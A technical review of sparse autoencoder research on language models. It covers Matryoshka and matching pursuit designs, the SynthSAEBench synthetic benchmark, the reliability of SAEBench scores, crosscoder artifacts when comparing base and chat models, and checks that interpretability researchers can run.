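Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the view that latents within a Matryoshka level can still be redundant or composed. They train a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2b, estimate how much each latent in the smallest level affects the model's next-word predictions, and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total effect. They then freeze the encoder directions of this core set, train the rest of a new SAE from scratch, and repeat the process. After seven rounds, 197 latents had appeared in both of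 the last two cores.

SAEs built around these 197 latents did better than standard Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and on the attribute-changing benchmark RAVEL, but their automated interpretability dropped sharply at the lowest L0 values. In the main version, the core latents don't count towards the limit on active latents, so silencing one doesn't make room for another, which removes much of the incentive for absorption. A version that did count them showed similar trends, so the exemption can't be the whole explanation.

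The RAVEL improvement is the more interesting result for independent factors, because the overlap penalty in *OrtSAE* did not improve RAVEL scores. But the selection favors latents that affect the model's predictions, and composed or hedged latents can meet that criterion well. If one is selected, freezing its encoder direction would carry the same mixture into every later SAE.

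## Which designs recover features best when the true features are known?

Tests on Gemma-2-2b can't show whether Matryoshka latents match the model's features, and most of the toy models have fewer than 50 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released a larger synthetic benchmark, SynthSAEBench, in February 2026. It has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions.

### The benchmark and its two scores

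In its hierarchies, each parent has four children, and a child fires more strongly when its parent does. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b.

The benchmark compared L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs, trained with L0 values from 15 to 45 and five random seeds for each setting. Every SAE had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models are presumably also too narrow. This narrow width encourages hedging in every design.

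One quality score is the direction match, the average cosine between decoder directions and the features paired with them. The other is firing F1, which treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its direction. Suppose a feature is present on 120 inputs, and the latent fires on 100 inputs, 80 of which contain the feature. Precision is then 0.80, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.73.

Neither score depends on how large a positive activation is, so shrinkage doesn't lower either one. It does lower the third measure, the share of variance the reconstruction explains.

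### The ranking

Matryoshka SAEs had the best direction match and firing F1, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on direction match and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs fell in between, with nearly equal results. This order held in most of the variations that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried, including one with deeper trees. The main exception was at the lowest L0, where many Matryoshka latents almost never fired.

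Even the best Matryoshka SAEs reached an F1 of only about 0.88, while supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. Raising L0 didn't close the gap, because the latents missed fewer features but fired on more inputs that didn't contain them.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features more strongly correlated, variance explained rose for every design except Matryoshka, F1 fell slightly, and the effects on the direction match were mixed. They attribute this to hedging, but correlated data are also easier to compress, so some of the improvement in reconstruction might occur without hedging.

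The correlations in this test were also weak. The benchmark uses random variables to decide which features fire, and at its default setting a typical pair of these variables has a correlation of about 0.05. The benchmark scales all the correlations down if any feature would share more than 99% of its variation with the others. By a rough calculation, this keeps the typical correlation below about 0.08 at any setting, whereas the five-feature experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* used 0.4. The effect could therefore be larger for strongly correlated features.

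In the standard benchmark, a feature's average strength is between 4 and 5. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of each feature's strength from 0.5 to as much as 10, the direction match improved for every design, probably because occasional very strong activations make a direction easier to find. F1 fell because weak activations became hard to distinguish from interference. At the high end of that range, L1 SAEs had the best direction match of the five designs.

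Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know why. In Bal's toy model, L1 dictionaries were clearly worse than TopK dictionaries, so the better design may depend on how much feature strengths vary. Nobody knows how much they vary in a language model. An SAE that shrinks activations doesn't necessarily have a worse dictionary.

### How matching pursuit exploits overlap

Matching pursuit's one-at-a-time selection consists of two steps, which the SAE repeats $k$ times, starting with the residual $r = x$:

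$$l = \arg\max_i\; d_i \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_l \cdot r)\, d_l.$$

If the directions have unit length, each repetition lowers the squared error by $(d_l \cdot r)^2$, whether or not the chosen latent's feature is present.

Suppose two active features have strengths 1 and 0.8, and their directions have a cosine of 0.3. The SAE picks the first feature's latent first and gives it an activation of 1.24, which includes part of the second feature. The second feature's latent then gets 0.73. The residual now points mostly in the opposite direction to the first feature. If $k$ is 3, the SAE next picks whichever latent points that way, even if that latent's feature is absent. An ordinary encoder is less likely to make this error because it doesn't use the residual to choose latents.

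An extra latent removes more error when directions overlap more. Among 4,096 random directions, the one closest to a random residual has a cosine of about 0.23 with it in 256 dimensions and 0.09 in 1,536. Adding that latent would therefore remove about 5% of the remaining squared error in 256 dimensions and less than 1% in 1,536.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the corresponding pattern when they varied the number of dimensions over this range at an L0 of 25. As the number of dimensions fell and features overlapped more, matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance, but their direction match and F1 got worse. The other designs explained less variance.

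*From Flat to Hierarchical*, which introduced these SAEs, reports better results for them on a synthetic tree of 20 concepts. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed parents into children, and Matryoshka SAEs separated the levels but distorted the similarities between siblings. Only matching pursuit SAEs recovered both the levels and the similarities, provided the siblings weren't too similar. This result is compatible with the failure on SynthSAEBench, because a set of only 20 concepts has few accidental overlaps for the encoder to exploit.

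The paper's results on vision models are harder to interpret. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations of four models better than other SAEs did at similar sparsity, which the paper takes as indirect evidence of features that ordinary encoders miss. But on SynthSAEBench, matching pursuit reconstructed activations better while recovering features less accurately. The paper also reports that on CLIP, a model of images and captions, more of matching pursuit's latents responded to both kinds of input. These latents could represent shared concepts, but latents that reduce leftover reconstruction error would also fire on both. The paper doesn't claim that the design is better in general, and warns that it may work poorly on representations without a hierarchy.

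Results on a language model match those from SynthSAEBench. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) describes three matching pursuit SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, each with about 32,000 latents. They reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with the same L0, but did worse at sparse probing and had much higher absorption rates. Chanin had hoped for less absorption because the design was meant for hierarchies. He cautions that testing a few SAEs is not a rigorous comparison.

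The selection rule suggests why matching pursuit absorbs features so easily. Suppose a parent and child have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and the dictionary contains $v_A$ and the absorbed child direction $(v_A + v_B)/\sqrt{2}$. When both features are present, the child's latent has the larger dot product with the input (1.41 against 1), so matching pursuit selects it first. That latent reconstructs the whole input, so the parent's latent stays off. An ordinary SAE's encoder has to learn to keep the parent's latent off when the child is present, but in matching pursuit this happens automatically.

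### Is the encoder to blame?

Matching pursuit has a more powerful encoder and learns worse features. Yet other researchers argue that the ordinary encoder is too weak.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-layer encoder can't always recover the right activations, even when they are uniquely determined. The amortisation gap is the loss from using one fixed encoder instead of solving for the best activations on each input. Suppose, for example, that three features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, with at most two active at once. Exactly one set of activations then produces each point, and the first feature is active across 240 degrees of the plane. But a ReLU latent fires only on one side of a straight line, so it must miss some of those points or fire where the feature is absent.

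In synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, solving for each input's activations separately recovered them more than 10% better than an SAE did, and produced a dictionary about 10% better. On GPT-2, a two-layer encoder produced latents with a median automated interpretability score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for an ordinary SAE. Solving for each input separately also scored about 0.6, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

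These experiments used uncorrelated features and a constant number of active ones, so they are weak evidence about hedging or absorption. They also left out TopK and JumpReLU. In the three-feature example, TopK with $k = 2$ would select the right latents because it compares them with one another, but some of their sizes would still be wrong.

SynthSAEBench's supervised probes are strong evidence that the encoder's form isn't the main limit on F1 on this benchmark. Much like an SAE latent, each probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and applies a threshold. A one-layer encoder could therefore detect the features with an F1 of about 0.97, but SAEs trained without supervision score 0.88 or less.

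*Stop Probing, Start Coding* separates the encoder's errors from the dictionary's more directly. It kept a trained SAE's dictionary but replaced the encoder with an algorithm that solves for each input's activations. This hardly improved recovery. With the true dictionary, the same algorithm performed almost perfectly, even with 10,000 features, so the paper concludes that the dictionary is the bottleneck.

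But replacing the encoder after training can't repair any damage it did to the dictionary during training. The paper also tested classical dictionary learning, which has no encoder and solves for each input's activations while learning the directions. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, this method recovered the features almost perfectly from 1,000 examples, while SAEs still did worse when given more data. Dictionary learning minimises the same kind of loss as an L1 SAE, so the encoder probably harmed the SAE's dictionary in this case. With 5,000 features, dictionary learning failed too, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true ones.

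On Gemma-2-2b, classifiers trained on the output of classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. The classifiers could combine all the latents, so these results don't show whether any single latent matched a concept.

*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, a follow-up by one of SynthSAEBench's authors, helps separate encoder errors from other causes of poor recovery. It trained a decoder with 4,096 directions on the features' true activations, which amounts to giving the SAE a perfect encoder. The direction match still reached only about 0.87. The best SAE in the original comparison had scored 0.78, so more than half of its shortfall from 1 remained.

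Hedging in the decoder can explain a shortfall of this size. Suppose a parent always appears with one of four equally likely children, all at the same strength, and none of the children has a latent. Even if the parent's latent fires perfectly, the squared error is lowest when its decoder adds a quarter of each child to the parent, and that decoder has a cosine of 0.89 with the parent.

The post also shows that a slightly better encoder can help. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, ran experiments on the benchmark with little human supervision and raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and the direction match to 0.84. One of its changes was an encoder that uses what its first reconstruction missed to correct the activations. With more than three rounds of correction, the SAE explained more variance but tracked the true features less well, much like matching pursuit. This can happen because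 a better encoder lowers the loss by reducing the reconstruction error, whether or not it finds the true features.

The resulting SAE's latents fire on almost exactly the right inputs, but their directions still differ substantially from those of the true features. Subtracting a latent's contribution from an activation would therefore also remove parts of other features.

### Which scores can be trusted on a language model?

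Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their results also apply to SAEs for language models because those SAEs show the same pattern. But this argument depends on the tests used for language models, and some of those tests are unreliable.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) checks six scores from SAEBench, the standard collection of such tests. Chanin repeated each test on one public SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training on Gemma-2-2b, and compared the scores with direction match across 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. In the table, the number after SCR (spurious correlation removal) and TPP (targeted probe perturbation) is how many latents the test switches off.

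| Score | Variation between repeats | Change as training continues | Rank correlation with direction match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.3% to 1.2% | Rises | +0.48 to +0.87 |
| SCR, 10 | 4.4% | Falls for two of four SAEs | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 | 6.2% | Falls for all four | −0.64 |
| TPP, 10 | 39% | Rises | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 | 2.8% | Falls for all four | +0.60 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | Rises | Not testable on synthetic data |
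| RAVEL (leaving other attributes unchanged) | 0.2% | Rises | Not testable on synthetic data |

A perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on SCR at the standard setting, which switches off 10 latents. SCR's correlation with the direction match ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often features fired or how much their strengths varied. TPP scores at the same setting were unrelated to the direction match. Chanin recommends against using either test.

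This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs on language models, since much of the evidence that these SAEs isolate concepts better came from SCR and TPP. It also weakens the support for reducing the inner levels' weights by a multiplier of 0.75. The results from sparse probing, absorption and SynthSAEBench itself still favour Matryoshka training.

Sparse probing can also miss poor feature recovery. On the synthetic data, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features with 16 latents, although their direction matches ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE left its sparse-probing and automated interpretability scores unchanged, because both tests use only the encoder. Neither test can detect a latent that fires correctly but has mixed features in its decoder, the problem that remained in the improved SAE on SynthSAEBench.

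Small differences between designs are even harder to measure. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma-2-2b with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the variants, and four of those seven were measures of reconstruction. On several of the others, the best variant differed from seed to seed.

The rank correlations in the table are evidence about language models only if SynthSAEBench resembles one. If it doesn't, a score could fail on the benchmark and still be useful. Chanin measured the variation between repeats and the falling scores on real models, so those results don't depend on the resemblance.

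Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they had to guess the benchmark's settings and that real features may not all be single directions. The benchmark's broad ranking is more credible than its exact scores because tests on language models rank the designs in a similar order.

Improvements tuned to the benchmark need separate testing on language models. The correcting encoder setting that worked on SynthSAEBench seemed to break on language models, and with gentler corrections any benefit was hard to distinguish from noise. According to *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, testing one such change properly on a language model can easily cost more than $1,000 in computing.

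## What false conclusions about a model can these distortions produce?

Distortions in a dictionary matter most when researchers use the dictionary to draw conclusions about the model. The best-documented mistakes come from comparing a model before and after further training.

### Concepts that only look new

A chat model is a base model, which only predicts text, that has been trained further to act as an assistant. To find what this training adds, researchers use a crosscoder, an SAE that learns one dictionary for both models. Each latent has a single activation $f_j$ but two decoder directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If $d_j^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero, the latent contributes almost nothing to the base model's reconstruction, so it appears to represent a concept that chat training created.

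Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this conclusion is often wrong when the crosscoder has an L1 penalty, which here takes the form

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

"Complete shrinkage", one of two errors that Minder and colleagues describe, can make a concept that the base and chat models share look exclusive to the chat model. Suppose a latent fires at 1 whenever a concept is present, and the concept has strength 1 in the chat model and $s$ in the base model. With squared error and an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best length for the base direction is $\max(0, s - \lambda/2)$, the same soft threshold as in an ordinary L1 SAE. At $\lambda = 0.2$, a concept with strength 0.1 in the base model gets a base direction of length zero.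 Stronger concepts can also be misclassified, because Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. A concept with strength 0.25 in the base model shouldn't qualify, but shrinkage reduces the base length to 0.15 and the chat length to 0.9, so the ratio falls from a quarter to a sixth.

The other problem is "latent decoupling", where the crosscoder represents a shared concept with one latent for the base model and another for the chat model. The sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$ for either one latent with two unit directions or two latents with one unit direction each. The reconstruction is also the same, so using a shared latent doesn't lower the loss. The chat latent then looks new even though the base model represents the concept in the same direction. The researchers found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents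 with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B.

A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on length, which removes the cause of complete shrinkage. It also limits the number of active latents, which favours one shared latent over two separate ones. This incentive also favours composed latents such as "red triangle", but in this case the shared latent is correct.

To test whether a chat-only latent is really specific to the chat model, Minder and colleagues measured how much of it the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$ contain:

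$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

The ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ compares how strongly latent $j$ is present in the two models' activations. A ratio near 0 means that the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models contain it equally. Fitting the latent separately to the crosscoder's base reconstruction and base error distinguishes complete shrinkage from decoupling. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the error, while decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction, where other latents supply it.

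The table counts a latent as falsely new if this ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | Falsely new latents, L1 | Falsely new latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 2,132 of 3,176 | 1 of 134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 1,210 of 2,442 | 13 of 97 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,071 of 1,844 | 2 of 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 235 of 246 | 0 of 0 |
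| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 58 of 59 | 0 of 0 |

The last two BatchTopK results contain no false positives only because decoder length identified no new latents at all.

Minder and colleagues also added latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the chat model on the result, and measured how much this closed the gap between its predictions and the real chat model's. They ranked 3,176 latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder by decoder length. Near the start of a response, the half that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by decoder length didn't identify the important latents, but ranking by the scaling test worked nearly as well as decoder length did in the BatchTopK crosscoder. With all their latents, both crosscoders closed 78% of the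 gap. The L1 crosscoder had captured the effect of chat training about as well as the BatchTopK one, so the mistake was using decoder length to decide which of its latents were new.

BatchTopK is also biased toward shared latents, because it ranks latents by their combined contribution to both models. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model can displace a new one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. Selecting latents for each model separately produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed the scaling test did not increase. Crosscoders also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts.

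### Silent latents and missed detections

A researcher may also wrongly conclude that a model doesn't recognise a concept because the latent for it stays off. Absorption can cause this mistake, as with the "starts with S" latent that didn't fire on "short". Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found a different example in Gemma-2-9B, described in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). One latent identified English prompts containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a positive example scores higher than a negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When they translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase. The model may still recognise the phrase in French, perhaps through a different feature.

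Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes, trained on the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, with five kinds of probe trained on the raw activations, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary probes improved results when the best method for each task was chosen on validation data. With plenty of data, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no average benefit when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong. When the test inputs differed from the training inputs, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

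Hedging and absorption could explain these results, but the evidence is mostly indirect. SAEs with a higher L0 did better, as expected if a low L0 causes latents to mix features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark also has a gap between supervised probes and SAE latents. This shows that SAE training alone can produce such a gap, but it may not have caused the one in these results.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Width made little difference on the 113 tasks. Narrow SAEs hedge more and wide ones absorb more, so the two effects might cancel, but that is a guess. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in the newer ones. If absorption caused most of the gap, Matryoshka training should have helped more. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a new design that beat its competitors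 on SAEBench but likewise improved only marginally on the 113 tasks.

A simpler explanation is that the SAE probes had less information. An SAE doesn't reconstruct the whole activation, while ordinary probes used all of it, and the SAE probes used at most 128 latents. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect set of features might be only slightly more useful than raw activations. To blame absorption for a missed example, a researcher would have to find the latent that contains the missing direction and show that the model uses it. The 113-task comparison did not include this test, which Chanin and colleagues ran for first letters.

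Researchers at Anthropic reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset when they used each latent's highest activation across all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets. SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% when they used only the last token. But the share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also combine information across tokens.

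Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that SAE probes for detecting personal information generalised from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire is an interpretability company describing its own customer project, but the result suggests that whether SAE probes do better depends on the task. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* also notes that positive and negative results need not conflict, because the studies use different classifiers, baselines and ways of combining tokens.

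Kantamneni and colleagues found one clear advantage for SAE latents on a grammar dataset with many wrong labels. On the mislabelled sentences, a single latent for ungrammatical text beat both logistic regression and a probe on 128 latents. A likely reason is that the SAE learned the latent's direction without those labels.

### Pushing on a mixed latent

Steering means adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations. If that direction mixes features, a feature other than the latent's concept may change the output, and researchers may wrongly attribute the change to the latent's concept.

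Suppose hedging has mixed a quarter each of "dog", "cat", "bird" and "fish" into a latent for "animal". If those features normally have strength 1, adding the latent's direction at strength 8 adds each of them at twice its normal strength. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use these four animals as an example of a combination that a model never sees in training, because one token cannot represent all of them. Latents can also contain negative amounts of other features, so steering towards "French poetry" might subtract "Harry Potter", and the negative of a feature's direction need not correspond to any concept.

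Mixing features in one latent may explain why SAE steering often works poorly in practice. The benchmark *AXBENCH* (2025) compares SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and supervised methods, using a language model to judge the steered text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that low L0 is part of the reason SAEs did poorly on it. Poor descriptions of the latents or badly chosen steering strengths could also contribute. One test would be to train two SAEs on the same layer, with L0s of 20 and 200, steer with matching latents at equal strength, and see whether the SAE with an L0 of 200 causes fewer side effects.

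If removing a latent changes nothing, a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. In Bal's toy model, a well-trained SAE had a latent that closely matched each of the 22 represented features, but two of these latents never fired when their feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a badly trained SAE, this happened for 17 of the 22.

One cause was that the network stored some pairs of features in opposite directions. Bal ignored sign when matching directions, as is common, so a latent for one feature also counted as a match for its opposite. Activations can't be negative, so the latent never fired for the opposite feature, but subtracting its direction still strengthened that feature. Removing the latent therefore suggested that the feature had no effect, while steering with the same latent showed that it did. This looks like absorption, but it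 doesn't require a hierarchy. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a close match, and one of those latents was inactive, so the sample is too small to estimate how common this is.

### The right output by the wrong route

Researchers use SAEs to describe what an activation contains. A transcoder is a similar model that predicts a layer's output from its input, so researchers use it to explain how the layer computes that output. A composed latent in a transcoder can therefore misrepresent the computation.

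Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

On random sparse inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these parts. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 in the rest. The transcoder learned an extra latent that fired on this repeated input and produced the outputs for all three coordinates. The latents for the individual coordinates shifted so that they didn't fire on it. The extra latent resembles a "red triangle" latent, but here the original layer certainly doesn't use the combination, because its equation treats every coordinate separately.

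The transcoder and the real layer behave differently when the input changes slightly. Suppose the extra latent computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and adds the result to the first three outputs. On the repeated input, it gives the correct value, 1. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the real layer lowers only $y_1$, but the latent lowers all three outputs to 0.9. A researcher studying the transcoder would wrongly conclude that $y_2$ depends on $x_1$ and that the layer had memorised the repeated input.

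The memorising latents appeared when the product of the sparsity penalty and the amount of repetition was large enough. Olah proposes penalising differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. The Jacobian lists how strongly each output responds to each input. This penalty removed the memorising latent, but the three separate latents remained slightly wrong. The penalty might fail if the transcoder uses large weights and very negative biases. Matching the layer's Jacobian exactly may also be undesirable, because superposition probably blurs it in real models. Olah describes the work as preliminary and asks readers to place little confidence in it. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs in language models, which themselves memorise some repeated text.

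*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related error in a toy model of logical operations. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to several later ones. If the model computes B from A and then C from B, the transcoder can instead compute both B and C directly from A. Its outputs are correct, but it gives the false impression that C doesn't depend on B.

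### Adding up separate effects

Researchers often measure what each latent does on its own and assume the effects add up. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested this assumption on several language models. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed different subsets of them, and measured a behaviour such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then tried to predict the results by adding up a fixed effect for each latent.

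This worked well in many settings, though never perfectly. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the sums typically missed about 2% of the variation. As a control, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with random mixtures that had the same total, and the sums then missed about 12%. The SAE latents did better than the random mixtures in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. This is evidence that SAE latents have more separable effects than arbitrary directions, but it is a weak test because a slightly hedged dictionary could also do better than random mixtures.

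Adding up the effects of individual latents predicted the effect of steering with several at once less well than it predicted the effect of removing several. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, ranking steering combinations by these sums gave a correlation of only 0.59 with their true order. Including an interaction term for each pair of latents raised this to 0.78. For removals, the average correlation was 0.98 without interaction terms and 0.996 with them.

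Additive effects don't prove that the latents are correct, either. Suppose a behaviour occurs only when both "red" and "triangle" are present, and the experiment keeps each latent half the time. With separate latents, the best sum of their effects misses a third of the variance. The composed dictionary scores better because it has a single "red triangle" latent, which leaves no interaction between latents to measure and no variance unexplained.

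### Checks a researcher can run

Suppose a latent fires on red triangles, and a researcher wants to know whether the model itself has a unit for them. Four checks would help, and they address different mistakes.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train wider dictionaries | Mixing from too few latents, if the latent's direction hardly changes | Absorption and composition, which extra width can encourage |
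| Train at several L0 values | Mixing from too few active latents, if the direction is stable over a wide range | Mixing with features that have no latent |
| Probe for "red" and "triangle" separately | The mistake of treating a silent latent as an absent concept | Whether the model uses the information |
| Remove the separate and combined directions from the model's activations | A combination that exists only in the SAE | Backup mechanisms elsewhere in the model |

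A researcher who widens the dictionary should also retrain at the original width with a different random seed, to see how much directions vary when only the seed changes. Raising L0 along with the width makes sense. In the L0 sweep, average decoder similarity can help exclude values that are clearly too low.

The probes should be trained on examples that separate the factors, such as red squares and blue triangles, and then tested on red triangles. If the "red" probe detects the colour while the "red" latent stays off, the model's activation contains the information and the SAE's latent has missed it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* points out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, so a randomised SAE is a useful control for any latent that seems to match one.

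Removing directions is the most direct test. The researcher takes the latent's decoder direction and subtracts whatever lies in the plane of the "red" and "triangle" directions. If a substantial remainder is left, it is scaled to a unit vector $u$ and removed from the model's own activations:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u.$$

One way to test a "red triangle" latent is to subtract the "red" and "triangle" components from its direction, then remove what remains from the model's activations. If this changes the model's behaviour on red triangles but not on red squares or blue triangles, the model probably uses something beyond the two separate features. If it has no effect, but removing "red" or "triangle" does, the latent is more likely a composition made by the SAE. The test can work even when the latent is inaccurate. For example, if its direction is the sum of perpendicular directions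 for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle", the subtraction leaves exactly the "red triangle" direction.

The remainder could also contain parts of unrelated features that hedging mixed into the latent, so it is best to check width and L0 first. If removing each direction separately has no effect, the researcher should remove them together, because the model may be able to use either the separate features or the combination.
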